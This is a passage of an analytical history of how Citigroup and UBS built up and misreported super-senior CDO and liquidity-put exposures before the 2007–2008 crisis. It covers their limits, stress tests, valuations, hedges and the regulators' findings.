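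Citigroup also earned fees when a deal closed. The *Memorandum for the Record* gives these as 1% in one passage and 0.375% to 0.5% in another. Spread over a put's average life of seven years, fees in the lower range added $0.5 million to $0.7 million a year and raised the return to between 96% and 170%.

The annual fees on the whole $25 billion came to only $25 million to $50 million. A 1% fall in the tranches' value would have cost $250 million, equal to five to ten years of fees. The desk's models put the fair price of the risk at about 0.02% a year, so the traders believed they were charging five to ten times that price. They also had little incentive to question the models. An unsigned internal document described in *The CDO Machine* warned that the bank paid them for completing deals, regardless of later losses, and that this gave them a motive to underprice the puts.

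### Credit risk and a refusal to buy

Citigroup's Capital Markets Approval Committee, which reviewed new financial products, approved the puts as low risk. It assessed the credit risk of the collateral but did not consider what would happen if the whole market for such paper stopped functioning.

A credit loss requires defaults, but investors can trigger a liquidity put by declining to buy new paper, as they did with the conduits in August 2007. A money market fund that hears bad news about mortgages has no reason to find out which CDOs are sound before it stops buying. The two risks are easy to confuse because both end with the bank owning the tranche.

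The funds that bought the CDOs' commercial paper could stop buying from every CDO at once, which would trigger all the puts together. If each of the seventeen puts had a 1% chance of being needed in a given year, and the chances were independent, the bank would expect to pay about $1.5 billion on one of them every six years or so. If the same cause triggered them all, it would expect to pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $25 billion in the other, more than a quarter of the Tier 1 capital Citigroup had at the start of 2007. Each put has the same expected payment in both cases, so a committee that looked at deals one by one could not have seen the difference.

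Around 2005 Citigroup's treasury department, which managed the bank's own funding, began adding up all the promises of cash contained in the bank's products, and worried about the size of the puts. Dominguez and the desk's analysts then modelled what might force the bank to pay, but by the end of 2005 Citigroup had written sixteen of its seventeen puts.

In an October 2006 memo, the bank's Financial Control Group criticised the pricing of the puts because it did not account for the risk that investors would refuse the paper. The group also warned that a downgrade of Citigroup itself could bring $26 billion of paper onto the balance sheet at once. Dominguez testified that, after much discussion of the memo, the bank decided the price was right because comparable products were selling for less. That reasoning did not address the group's concern about the total exposure.

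The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, knew that Citibank had issued the puts. At the time, an enforcement order that followed Citigroup's dealings with Enron required it to have a process for reviewing new products. The regulator checked that the process existed but did not examine how the puts could affect the bank's balance sheet.

### Limits on face value

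The treasury capped the total amount of the puts. After granting one last exception, it held to the cap, which led the desk to stop writing puts in early 2006, although Dominguez would have preferred to continue. The treasury was worried about cash and did not need to forecast house prices to set the cap.

Murray Barnes, who had overseen the risks of Citigroup's credit trading since 2005, told the commission that the bank's market-risk department had set a separate notional limit on super-senior positions before 2007, and that the limit covered positions retained through the puts (Barnes 2010, *Testimony of Murray Barnes*). He reported to the chief risk officer through one superior and did not depend on the traders for pay. Dominguez likewise testified that the desk had always treated the puts as if they were already on the balance sheet.

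The arithmetic of the limit was therefore sound. What remained was to choose its size, and here the belief that super seniors were safe came back in. In simplified form, a risk manager might reason:

notional limit = largest acceptable loss ÷ worst plausible loss per dollar

Suppose the bank can accept a loss of $250 million on super seniors. The limit is $25 billion if the worst plausible loss is 1%, but only $760 million if it is 33%, about the share Citigroup wrote off in the last quarter of 2007. A notional limit keeps a trader from making a position look smaller than it is, but it doesn't protect the bank if the loss estimate behind it is wrong.

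According to the *Memorandum for the Record*, Dominguez usually asked for the limits to be revised once a year, between December and February, and mostly for an increase because the market was growing. The two sides bargained, cutting some limits to raise others, and the risk managers sometimes refused. A limit that rises with the market is highest just before a boom ends.

On 14 February 2008 the Comptroller of the Currency sent Vikram Pandit, Citigroup's new chief executive, the results of two examinations. *Supervisory Letter 2008-05* (2008) compared the desk that Dominguez ran, which built CDOs out of actual securities, with the ABS Correlation desk, which built them out of credit default swaps. Only Dominguez's desk had limits on super seniors. The ABS Correlation desk had moved into structuring whole CDOs without systems that could report its risks to the bank's central records. When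 it asked for new limits to support the change, senior business managers backed the request and the risk managers "stood down".

Barnes's testimony is consistent with the letter if his limit covered only the first desk. In that case, the limit would have excluded deals made of swaps, which Dominguez estimated were a quarter to a third of Citigroup's CDO positions.

The regulator found the same deference elsewhere. Risk managers had agreed to raise the limit on certain risky loans for company takeovers from $8 billion to $20 billion, although they knew lending standards had slipped. The limit on loans the bank had promised but not yet sold grew from $35 billion in June 2005 to $100 billion in March 2007. These increases suggest that the bank's limits were lax beyond its super-senior holdings.

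The letter has its own bias, because its writers were explaining losses at a bank they had supervised throughout, and they could have asked about the puts years earlier. One of the regulator's examiners told the commission's staff that the puts had not appeared in any risk system available to the examiners. But the detail about the two desks is specific, and Citigroup could easily have disproved it if it were false.

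Meanwhile, other parts of the bank were pulling back from mortgages. The Comptroller of the Currency found that the mortgage trading desk understood its products, managed the risks actively and avoided significant losses. Bushnell testified that the unit that turned home loans into securities had been buying fewer subprime loans because it was worried about the market, and that he had not known this at the time. Regulators who met Citigroup's managers in November 2007 wrote in their notes that the CDO business had reacted late and that the businesses had not talked to each other.

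### Stress tests that showed no loss

In the written answers, Barnes described three stress tests that the bank applied to all its trading businesses, including the super seniors. Each test estimated how much the bank might lose over three months.

The first test applied market movements since the late 1990s to the bank's current holdings, one 65-day period at a time, and ranked the results from the largest loss to the largest gain. The second took the worst 65 days for each kind of risk separately and assumed they all happened together, which was much harsher because it removed the benefit of diversification. Both would have shown no loss on the super seniors until September 2007, because even the worst 65 days in the period the tests drew on included no fall in their value.

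The third test was supposed to correct for this by letting risk managers use their judgment. They had to imagine a loss with only a 3 in 10,000 chance of happening, the same as the chance of default implied by Citigroup's own AA rating. For the super seniors, they assumed that the spread, the extra interest investors demand for bearing risk, would rise by up to 50%. Bond insurers were then selling protection on these tranches for about 0.1% a year, so a 50% increase would add only about 0.05 percentage points.

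The rough effect on price is the change in spread multiplied by the life of the security. Over seven years, 0.05% a year comes to 0.35%, or $150 million on $43 billion. The write-down in the last quarter of 2007 was about 95 times as large.

Bushnell told the commission that Citigroup had stressed real estate losses beyond anything in the historical record. That may be true of other models or other mortgage holdings, but it is hard to reconcile with Barnes's account of the super seniors, for which the harshest test was a small change in a very small number.

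### Why the positions stayed at par

Until 30 June 2007 Citigroup generally carried its super seniors at par, the full amount it had paid. The tranches seldom traded, so the CDO business had no market price to go by and instead compared the interest on its holdings with the interest on similar tranches that had recently been sold. The comparisons included other super seniors, credit default swaps on super seniors, and the top tranches of CDOs made of company loans. Since new tranches were still selling at equally low rates, the old ones appeared to be worth what they had cost.

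Citigroup's valuation method was a recognised one and used real transactions, but it had two weaknesses. The buyers of the comparable tranches were mainly banks, insurers and commercial paper vehicles that relied on the same ratings, so the prices they paid were not independent evidence of safety. The method also could not reflect trouble in the mortgages until it affected sales of new CDOs, although lower CDO tranches had been losing value since the spring. The traders' business was responsible for the valuations, which the finance department then checked.

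By September 2007 nobody was issuing new CDOs, so Citigroup had no new deals to compare its holdings with. It built a model that forecast house prices, employment and interest rates, estimated the payments on the underlying mortgages, and calculated how much of those payments would reach each tranche. The model at first produced a very modest markdown. Large markdowns followed as the market worsened from October.

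The Comptroller of the Currency accepted that Citigroup's new valuation method was within the range of market practice but criticised how the bank chose the discount rate, which converts future payments into a value today. Citigroup based that rate partly on the spreads of CDOs made of company loans, which had little in common with subprime mortgages. Some people in the bank favoured valuing the mortgage securities first and building up from there, which would have led to larger write-downs.

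### From $13 billion to $55 billion

On 15 October 2007 Citigroup told investors that its investment bank had $13 billion of subprime exposure. On 4 November it disclosed $55 billion. A presentation to the board's audit and risk committee, also dated 15 October, already contained nearly the same total, so the $42 billion increase did not come from buying more mortgages. The commission's letter to Citigroup quotes the figures that make up the presentation's total.

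| Type of exposure | Told to investors, 15 October | Shown to the board's committee, 15 October | Disclosed 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime exposure other than super seniors | $13 billion | $13 billion | About $12 billion |
| Super seniors held outright | Left out | $16 billion | $18 billion |
| Liquidity puts and the paper bought under them | Left out | $27 billion | $25 billion |
| Total | $13 billion | $56 billion | $55 billion |

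The $12 billion is the November total minus the $43 billion of super seniors. The commission described the committee's figure as $55 billion, presumably because of rounding. The super seniors total $43 billion in both of the last two columns but are divided differently, perhaps because the October presentation grouped some other commitments, listed as par puts, with the liquidity puts.

When the commission asked about the gap, Charles Prince, the chief executive until November 2007, replied in writing that the bank had regarded the super seniors and the puts as "fundamentally different in character" from the subprime assets that were already losing money. Asked in person, he said that executives' view of what counted as subprime exposure had changed as events unfolded, LAist reported. Robert Rubin, a senior director, replied that others had prepared the presentation and the call with investors.

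Bushnell was more direct, testifying that the gap came from how the bank defined exposure and what it thought it could possibly lose. The bank had therefore left $43 billion out of the public figure for the same reason that its stress tests had shown nothing. Investors expect an "exposure" figure to measure what the bank holds, and to judge the chance of a loss separately.

News of the super-senior exposure had also spread slowly inside Citigroup. Thomas Maheras, who co-headed the investment bank until October 2007, recalled hearing about it in August or early September and reporting it upwards at once. Bushnell agreed that the chief executive and the board had probably not known about it before September. Earlier in 2007, directors had heard that Citigroup had much less subprime exposure than its rivals because its consumer bank had avoided the riskiest loans. The Comptroller of the Currency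 concluded that this focus on the consumer bank had hidden the investment bank's positions.

### The executives' defence

In *Testimony of Thomas Maheras* (2010), Maheras attributed the losses to securities that paid very little interest, that the rating agencies placed above AAA, and that nearly everyone in the industry considered among the safest available. He denied that reckless trading had caused them. The CDO business brought in less than 2% of the investment bank's revenue of more than $27 billion in 2006. Maheras said nobody had conceived of house prices falling by 30% to 40%. Barnes added that even with hindsight it was hard to see how anyone could have predicted such a fall, let alone modelled it. Dominguez also blamed an unprecedented collapse, and thought the ratings on the underlying mortgage securities had been wrong.

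Much of this is credible. Bond insurers risked their own survival on the same belief that super seniors were safe, and a bank that thought them dangerous would hardly have kept $43 billion of them for so little income. Citigroup's managers were also watching subprime mortgages. When lower CDO tranches began to fall in value in early 2007, they cut the bank's holdings of them because they thought they were risky.

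The comparison with revenue is much weaker. The business's best annual revenue was less than 2% of $27 billion, or at most about $540 million, so the write-down in one quarter equalled more than 26 years of revenue at that level. Bushnell similarly noted that $43 billion was under 2% of Citigroup's balance sheet, but it was also 47% of the bank's Tier 1 capital at the start of 2007, and capital absorbs losses.

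An unimaginable fall in house prices does not explain the timing of Citigroup's losses. Phil Angelides, who chaired the commission, pointed out that national house prices had fallen only about 5% by the end of 2007, when Citigroup had already taken its first enormous write-downs. Barnes replied that, under the bank's model, most of the super seniors would still repay in full, including all those behind the liquidity puts. The write-down came mainly from the very high discount rate that Citigroup had to use once the market had vanished. This is a fair defence of the early credit judgments, and the mortgages in the older deals were indeed better. But it means that Citigroup could lose billions well before house prices had fallen by 30%, simply because other investors feared that they would. Some of the tranches did later miss payments.

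Dominguez also testified that, apart from the puts, Citigroup had meant to sell its super seniors, but the market froze in the late summer of 2007 before it had done so. The bank's own list of deals fits this account poorly. Of the 30 CDOs whose super seniors it held outright, 26 had closed by the end of March 2007, and 19 of those by the end of 2006. The list doesn't give the amount held from each deal, so the later ones could have been larger, and Dominguez recalled that much of the desk's own holdings dated from 2007. Still, Citigroup had months in which to sell most of them. The Comptroller of the Currency offers a simpler explanation: selling or hedging the tranches at the start would have reduced the income from each deal. In the written answers, Dominguez said that the bank did sometimes try to hedge, but that few firms could take on such large positions for such a small return.

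The claim that the collapse was unforeseeable would also be more convincing if Citigroup had examined the loans. Prince wrote that before 2007 the bank had no tools of its own for judging the mortgage securities inside its CDOs and relied on ratings, as was standard in the industry. The CDO desk did consult the bank's mortgage traders about the securities going into a deal, perhaps forty to sixty times per deal, asking whether they foresaw something drastic, such as fraud by the lender. According to Dominguez, the traders never advised against a purchase because of fraud.

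Better analysis alone might not have limited the exposure. Bushnell testified that risk managers could have run a scenario with house prices falling by 30% to 40%, but that people would surely have questioned the result. A limit tied to capital would have applied whether or not anyone believed the scenario. A limit of 10% of Tier 1 capital, for example, would have held the super seniors to about $9 billion. Giving up the other $34 billion would have cost Citigroup only $34 million to $68 million a year at the rates it charged for the puts. The larger loss would have been in fees for arranging CDOs, because many of those deals could close only if somebody took the top tranche. Those fees brought the cash desk about $400 million in revenue a year.

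## UBS's super-senior holdings, 2005–2008

Most business lines at UBS had no cap on the face value of their super seniors, whereas Citigroup capped at least some of its own. By the summer of 2007, UBS held about $50 billion of super seniors. Between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008, it wrote down $42.8 billion on American mortgages and related debt, far more than most of its competitors. Super seniors were the largest source of the loss, at $21.7 billion.

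The Swiss Federal Banking Commission began its investigation in January 2008 by requiring UBS to investigate itself, using a detailed questionnaire. The bank responded in April and published a summary later that month, the *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs*. The regulator made its own inquiries and conducted interviews, and in September it confirmed the bank's account of the causes. Because the two accounts share much of their evidence, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would have been.

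### A growth plan with little room for risk

UBS wanted to catch up with its rivals in fixed income, which covers trading in bonds and related products. Blundell-Wignall, Atkinson and Lee (2008), in *The Current Financial Crisis*, report that it ranked ninth, with revenue of about $6.2 billion in 2006, compared with about $10.5 billion at Citigroup and $11.5 billion at Deutsche Bank. An outside consultant told UBS that its investment bank lagged the leaders most in fixed income, and singled out mortgage securities and subprime among the gaps. In March 2006 the investment bank presented a plan to close them.

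The group's executive board approved the plan on condition that the bank tightly controlled complex, hard-to-sell positions. Kirkpatrick (2009), in *The Corporate Governance Lessons from the Financial Crisis*, summarises the target for 2006 to 2010 as a significant increase in revenue with only moderate growth in risk-weighted assets. The board never specifically decided to increase the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages, but a trader looking to raise revenue with little increase in measured risk would soon have found AAA mortgage debt.

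Senior managers at UBS enforced some of the bank's limits. They repeatedly refused the investment bank's requests for higher risk limits and for permission to finance particular company takeovers. After heavy losses on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, UBS strictly preferred securities, which it expected to be able to sell, to loans that it might have to keep. Before the crisis, observers generally considered its balance sheet one of the best among its peers. UBS's caution probably made super seniors more attractive inside the bank, because they were securities and used almost none of the limits that managers were refusing to raise.

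### Cheap money and a thin margin

Because super seniors paid so little interest, the profit depended on how cheaply the desk could borrow. UBS had a AA+ credit rating, and its treasury raised money for the whole group. Until the summer of 2007, the treasury lent to every business on the same terms, regardless of how risky the assets were or how long the business meant to keep them. According to Blundell-Wignall and colleagues, the desks paid less than Libor, which was less than they would have paid in the market.

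For example, suppose a super-senior tranche pays 0.1 percentage points above Libor. A desk that borrows at 0.1 points below Libor earns 0.2 points, or $2 million a year on $1 billion. If the treasury instead charged the desk for funding that lasted the full life of the tranche, at perhaps 0.15 points above Libor, it would lose $500,000 a year. So the trade could be profitable for the desk only because the rest of the bank was subsidising it.

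Kirkpatrick puts the actual margin at 0.2 percentage points. On $50 billion of super seniors, that comes to $100 million a year, about 2% of the gap between UBS's fixed income revenue and Citigroup's. UBS's super-senior losses by mid-2008 equaled 217 years of that income.

UBS held some of the tranches to complete its own deals as well as to earn the margin, because a CDO could often go ahead only if somebody took the top tranche. It kept about $29 billion of them from CDOs it had built, and as much as 60% of a deal stayed on its books. It bought the other $20.8 billion from third parties, according to the passages of the shareholder report that Salmon reproduces in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. These purchases show that UBS also wanted super seniors as an investment, for a margin of about $42 million a year, whereas Salmon had supposed that banks held them because they could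 not sell them.

The trade was better for the traders than for the bank. UBS calculated bonuses from revenue after staff costs, without distinguishing between profits from skill and profits from cheap funding. In many of these transactions, the desk could also record the profit on the first day. For example, a margin of 0.2 percentage points a year on $1 billion would total $14 million over seven years, before discounting. A desk that recorded the whole amount at once would earn a bonus on it in the year of purchase, and the tranche's later performance would not directly affect that bonus.

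The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn higher bonuses. Bonuses may still have influenced how much they bought, because people who believe an asset is safe will buy more of it if their pay depends on volume.

### AMPS, NegBasis and unhedged positions

UBS divided its super seniors into three groups according to their hedges. In a NegBasis trade, the bank insured all of a single tranche with one counterparty, often a bond insurer. In an AMPS (Amplified Mortgage Portfolio) trade, it bought protection on only a small share of the value of a portfolio of tranches, typically 2% to 4%. The third group had no hedge yet.

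| Group | Protection | Share of super-senior losses by the end of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| AMPS | Usually the first 2% to 4% of losses | 63%, or about $5.9 billion |
| NegBasis | The whole position | 37% together with the unhedged group, or about $3.5 billion |
| Unhedged | None | Included in the 37% above |

The dollar amounts are calculated from UBS's statement that super seniors caused half of its $18.7 billion of losses in 2007. Salmon, who calls AMPS the largest group, read the bank's definition several times and was still unsure what the protection covered. The regulator's report calls it first-loss protection, so the seller covered losses up to a few per cent of the position's value and UBS bore the rest. A similar policy on a $1 million house would pay for the first $30,000 of damage and nothing more, even if the house burned down.

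The next table applies this to $1 billion of super seniors with 3% protection. UBS's loss is the fall in value minus $30 million, or zero if the fall is smaller than that.

| Fall in value | Loss before protection | Payment from the hedge | UBS's loss | Net exposure reported to senior managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $10 million | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | $30 million | $30 million | 0 | 0 |
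| 5% | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million | 0 |
| 10% | $100 million | $30 million | $70 million | 0 |
| 30% | $300 million | $30 million | $270 million | 0 |

The hedge covers small losses in full, but only a tenth of the loss if the position falls by 30%. If the bank had subtracted only the protection it had bought, it would have reported an exposure of $970 million. It reported zero because the desk considered the position fully hedged.

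UBS chose the 2% to 4% by analysing past price movements, which indicated that this much protection would cover any loss. In the earlier hypothetical example, the AAA security's price has a daily volatility of 0.01%, or about 0.16% over a year of 250 trading days. A 3% fall would then be about 19 standard deviations, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution.

According to the Risk.net article *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the bank's VaR and stress tests also relied on recent history, using five years of fairly favourable conditions. The hedge therefore couldn't protect against an error in the VaR, because if those years were a poor guide to the future, the bank would both underestimate its risk and buy too little protection.

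Insuring a super senior completely would have taken about half of a 0.2-point margin. Bond insurers charged about 0.1% a year for full cover, according to the prices Citigroup used in its stress tests. Blundell-Wignall and colleagues conclude that the thin margins encouraged UBS to hedge as little as possible.

NegBasis trades covered the whole loss, but the insurers' ability to pay declined as the CDOs they had insured lost value. UBS generally arranged the hedge after it had acquired a tranche, so some tranches were still unhedged when the crisis began.

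The CDO desk was convinced that it could sell the whole $50 billion at short notice or buy more protection. It had some reason to think a market existed, since it had bought $20.8 billion there itself. But UBS was one of the few large holders of super seniors, along with Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, so if it became a seller, the market would lose one of its main buyers.

### Why keeping a tranche seemed to reduce risk

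Before a CDO was ready, UBS held the bonds that would go into it, unhedged, in what bankers called a warehouse. When the CDO was complete, UBS sold the lower tranches to investors, kept the super-senior tranche, and hedged it. The fixed income managers therefore believed that completing a CDO and keeping the super-senior tranche reduced the bank's risk.

Their argument was reasonable for a single deal, because a bank that turns $1 billion of BBB mortgage bonds into a CDO and sells the lowest 40% has passed on the part most likely to lose money. But the bank then buys more bonds for the next deal. The table shows the result if it refills a $1 billion warehouse after every deal, keeps 60% of each CDO, and treats each retained tranche as fully hedged.

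| CDOs completed | Bonds in the warehouse | Retained super seniors | Actual holdings | Holdings after netting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $1 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.6 billion | $1 billion |
| 10 | $1 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion | $1 billion |
| 50 | $1 billion | $30 billion | $31 billion | $1 billion |

After fifty such deals, the bank would hold about as many super seniors as UBS kept from its own CDOs. Its reported exposure would be the same as on the first day, because the reports would include only the warehouse.

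This also helps to explain why both the CDO team and the mortgage securities team asked for higher risk limits in 2007, even though super seniors used almost no VaR. An internal paper from the end of May 2007 predicted considerable growth in securitisation, and said that it would require a large increase in VaR limits and more room on the balance sheet. The unhedged bonds in the warehouse presumably counted towards the VaR limits. If so, the limits could slow the production of new CDOs, but they did not cap the stock of finished super seniors.

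Kirkpatrick reports that people at UBS identified the warehouse as a problem in late 2005 and again in the third quarter of 2006. But the bank did not limit the combined face value of the warehouse and the retained tranches until the third quarter of 2007.

### How the position dropped out of the reports

UBS treated its super seniors as "VaR neutral", so its main internal risk reports left them out. A suspicious manager could have asked for the amounts held, which required no risk model, but UBS gave senior managers only net figures, which excluded hedged positions, including those with AMPS protection. To fix both omissions, UBS would have had to correct the VaR model and separately report gross figures.

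UBS had no concise overview of all its subprime positions, which several businesses held separately. Its data systems also contained too little information about the underlying loans, such as the year lenders made them. The year mattered because the quality of subprime loans varied from one year to the next.

The regulator later reported that in August 2007 UBS held 173.8 billion Swiss francs of positions that would lose money if the American mortgage market fell, and 66.1 billion of positions that would gain. Netting these across the whole bank would still have shown an exposure of 107.7 billion francs. UBS missed it because it subtracted the full value of a tranche when the hedge covered only a small part of it, and because no one added up the exposures of its businesses.

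Backtesting, the usual check on a VaR model, gave no warning either. It counts exceptions, the days on which trading losses exceed the VaR figure, and a 99% VaR should produce fewer than one per quarter on average. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reports that UBS had 16 in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998.

The long gap without exceptions covers more than 2,000 trading days, on which an accurate model would have produced about 20. By this count the VaR had been too high for years, which would have reassured anyone checking whether the model underestimated losses. But counting past losses cannot reveal the risk of a security if nothing has yet happened to move its price.

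Stress tests, the group executive board's main tool for managing risk, should have filled this gap. But the bank had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic, and senior managers and directors did not sufficiently challenge the remaining scenarios, according to the regulator.

### Approvals that came after the purchase

UBS had two procedures that could have drawn attention to the position. A new business initiative required a review of a whole type of business before it began, while a transaction requiring prior approval went to risk controllers individually. UBS used the second procedure for its CDOs and AMPS trades, although the regulator thought the volume of AMPS trades called for the first.

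When controllers review transactions individually, if they accept one $1 billion tranche with its rating and hedge, they will probably accept the next 49, since each looks the same. A review of the whole business also requires them to decide how much of it the bank should do. The regulator thought such a review might have led to a ceiling on face value. UBS was preparing such a ceiling in mid-2007 but dropped it when the market collapsed.

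The approvals for AMPS trades also came too late to keep the super senior off UBS's books, because the process began only after the bank had bought or retained it. A controller who refused the trade would have left the tranche on the books without even 3% protection. Approving the hedge was therefore the sensible decision, but it removed the exposure from the net figures.

UBS's internal auditors had repeatedly criticised both procedures and the investment bank's computer systems, but they never warned about subprime securities. Blundell-Wignall and colleagues quote the shareholder report as saying that managers were mainly concerned with making approvals faster. They also report that UBS replaced departing senior risk managers with people from sales. UBS admitted that its market risk controllers had not sufficiently challenged the CDO desk as its subprime holdings grew, Lanka Business Online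 reported.

A review of the whole business might not have kept the position small. UBS's managers shared Citigroup's belief that super seniors could hardly lose money, so they might well have set a high limit. But they would at least have had to put that limit in writing and defend each increase.

### The balance-sheet limits that UBS rejected

A balance sheet limit caps the total value of the assets a business may hold. Like a notional limit, it would have counted the super seniors in full, whatever their VaR. UBS had never treated the size of its balance sheet as a measure of risk, but in 2005 its senior managers became concerned about how fast the balance sheet was growing and began to discuss hard limits.

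In January 2007 UBS set up a committee to manage its assets and liabilities. The investment bank wanted to give that committee's measures a chance before any hard limits were set. In March 2007 the Group Risk Subcommittee, a body of senior managers, turned down a request for hard limits for the time being and told the group treasurer to keep working on a funding model that would charge more for some assets than for others. UBS introduced the model in the second and third quarters of 2007, and hard limits on the business lines in the third and fourth quarters, after the market for super seniors had frozen.

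The argument against hard balance-sheet limits was reasonable. Like notional limits, they ignore differences in risk, so they can force a bank to give up safe business that earns a small but reliable margin. If the bank's other risk measures are accurate, a balance-sheet limit adds cost but little safety. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission accepted that rejecting the limits had been a legitimate business decision.

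But the investment bank's managers were relying on risk measures such as VaR being accurate, and a hard limit would have protected UBS if they weren't. The limit would have cost UBS a margin of 0.2 points on any super seniors it had to give up, or $20 million a year for every $10 billion. If the VaR was wrong, UBS could have lost $4.3 billion on the same $10 billion, based on its write-downs of about 43% of face value by the middle of 2008. The limit would have been worth its cost even if the managers had expected such a loss only once in two centuries.

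A cap on the whole group might still have left room for the super seniors if other businesses had shrunk. Caps on individual business lines could have constrained the CDO desk, but UBS lacked those too. A higher internal price for long-term funding could also have constrained the desk, since the trade depended on such a small margin.

### Warnings before August 2007

UBS's own fixed income researchers noticed parts of the problem. They published pessimistic work on subprime mortgages and gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" From early 2007 they also questioned whether models could value subprime securities properly, or whether traded indices gave a better price. But they did not expect losses to reach AAA securities, so a manager of the CDO desk could have read all their work and still kept the super seniors.

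A more specific warning came from losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house hedge fund that UBS had launched in June 2006 to invest the bank's money and, later, that of rich clients. The fund lost money on subprime securities, and UBS closed it in May 2007. The internal auditors analysed the losses for the Group Risk Subcommittee and pointed out that the lower tranches of a CDO could erode suddenly and leave the AAA tranches exposed.

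That was the weakness of a super senior. The regulator found no sign that anybody had followed up the point. The subcommittee did ask for an in-depth study of whether the investment bank had risks like the fund's, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. The fund did further damage because setting it up had drawn staff away from the investment bank, and bringing its positions back took up senior managers' time in the months when UBS could still have reduced its holdings.

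According to Blundell-Wignall and colleagues, senior managers and the board identified subprime as a major risk in September 2006 but took comfort from the AAA ratings and the investment bank's assurances. Some competitors began cutting their exposure around that time, whereas UBS added super seniors in the first half of 2007. Kirkpatrick reports that the chairman's office and the chief executive first received a full picture of the position on 6 August 2007.

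The managers were still buying super seniors in the second quarter of 2007, which is good evidence that they trusted their hedges and did not privately expect a collapse. The people who knew most about the position were therefore the least likely to report it as a danger. The board needed a figure that did not depend on their opinion of the risk, and gross holdings would have provided one.

### The liquidity reserve

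UBS made a similar mistake with its liquidity reserve, the money a bank keeps so that it can pay its debts if lenders stop renewing their loans. The safest reserves, such as cash or short-term government bonds, often earn less than the bank pays to borrow the money. UBS expected the desk that managed its reserve to make a profit, so the desk invested part of the reserve in asset-backed securities.

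This portfolio contained $29 billion of securities in December 2006 and $30 billion in June 2007. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* describes the securities as rated AAA and AA, with 95% based on American assets. The collateral included home loans, commercial mortgages, car loans, student loans and credit card debt. The same investors bought all these securities and stopped buying most of them at about the same time, despite the apparent diversification by borrower.

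Both the traders and the risk controllers assumed that UBS could sell the portfolio within a month at an acceptable price. It could not, and the bank wrote down $1.99 billion, about 7% of the portfolio. This was a far smaller share than it lost on the super seniors.

The size of the write-down understates how badly the securities failed as a liquidity reserve. Suppose a bank has to repay $30 billion within a month and holds $30 billion of securities that will eventually pay back 93% of their value. If nobody will buy them this month, the bank can default even though its long-term loss is only $2.1 billion. A liquidity reserve works only if the bank can still sell it when other banks are also short of cash. UBS had put mortgage securities in its reserve, which made the reserve depend on the market most likely to cause such a shortage.

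### The write-downs and the regulator's finding

UBS wrote down $18.7 billion in 2007 and another $19 billion in the first quarter of 2008. The total of $42.8 billion implies about $5.1 billion more in the second quarter. Cumulative losses on super seniors rose from about $9.4 billion to $21.7 billion in the first half of 2008. *UBS reveals $19 billion more subprime losses*, another Risk.net article, reports that the chairman, Marcel Ospel, stepped down in April 2008 and that the bank sought 15 billion francs of new capital from its shareholders.

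The Swiss Federal Banking Commission attributes almost all of the other $21.1 billion to the liquidity desk's asset-backed securities and the in-house hedge fund. Its other figures do not quite fit this division, because the fund accounted for about 22% of all write-downs, or $9.4 billion, and the liquidity reserve for $1.99 billion, which leaves nearly $10 billion. Part of this presumably came from the warehouse, which the regulator also names as a source of losses. The super-senior share is clearer, at about half of total write-downs both at the end of 2007 and six months later.

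In September 2008 the regulator concluded that UBS had violated the requirement of proper business conduct in Swiss banking law. The bank had neither correctly assessed nor adequately limited the risks of its super seniors and other mortgage securities, which the regulator called a "grave omission". The regulator based its conclusion on the combination of weaknesses and did not consider each one a breach in itself.

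A bank could reasonably do without balance-sheet limits if its VaR and stress tests worked, or use a rough VaR if it also capped the face value of its positions. For most of its super seniors, UBS had neither an accurate risk measure nor a cap. It did have VaR limits, but the super seniors used hardly any of them. The claim that there were no limits is therefore not quite true of UBS, though it is closer to the truth there than at Citigroup.

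The regulator took no action against any of UBS's current directors or executives, and described some severance payments to departed managers as irritating but contractually owed. It also maintained that no one could have foreseen the practical effects of the crisis or how quickly it would spread. The regulator had supervised UBS throughout and acknowledged that supervisors had missed the danger too, so it had its own reasons to stress that the crisis was unpredictable.

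The defence is fair for the speed of the collapse, but much weaker for UBS's reporting. Protection on 3% of a position leaves the other 97% unprotected, and UBS could have reported the unprotected share at any time from its own trading records, without predicting American house prices.

In October 2008 the Swiss National Bank created a fund to take over up to $60 billion of UBS's troubled assets, a limit later cut to $39.1 billion. UBS lost 20.9 billion francs that year. When it announced the loss, it said that its balance sheet had been too large and that the controls meant to limit its exposure had failed, according to *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*.

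## Hedges bought from AIG and the bond insurers, 2005–2008

A bank could insure a super senior in full, as UBS did in its NegBasis trades. The main sellers of this insurance were American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurance companies, and the bond insurers, whose only business is guaranteeing debt payments. Merrill Lynch relied on these sellers to cover losses on tens of billions of dollars of super seniors. In two quarters, it wrote down its claims on bond insurers by $6 billion.

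### How full insurance brought an exposure to zero

An insurer that guarantees a debt makes any payments the borrower misses. The seller of a credit default swap provides much the same protection for a regular fee.

Full cover cost about half of a 0.2-point margin, so a bank that insured a $1 billion super senior tranche kept about $1 million a year, apparently without risk. A desk that recorded several years of this income on the first day, as desks at UBS could, was relying on the insurer to stay solvent for the life of the tranche.

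Insurance could also reduce the capital a bank needed. In the trading book, a bank's own model could treat any loss on the tranche as offset by an equal gain on the swap, so the pair had almost no VaR. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness*, Citigroup judged that some super seniors needed almost no capital even unhedged, because their prices hardly moved. Citigroup often bought insurance from a bond insurer such as Ambac for the tranches it kept, and presumed that this had neutralised the risk.

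The bank took on a new risk, that the insurer would fail. But a swap sold at a fair price has no market value on the first day, so the bank's claim on the insurer starts at zero and grows only as the tranche loses value.

### Wrong-way risk

Wrong-way risk is the risk that a hedge's provider weakens in the same events that make the hedge necessary. Suppose an insurer has $5 billion of capital and guarantees $60 billion of super-senior tranches for several banks, including one that holds $20 billion of them. The table shows what happens if all the tranches lose the same share of their value and the insurer can pay only from its capital.

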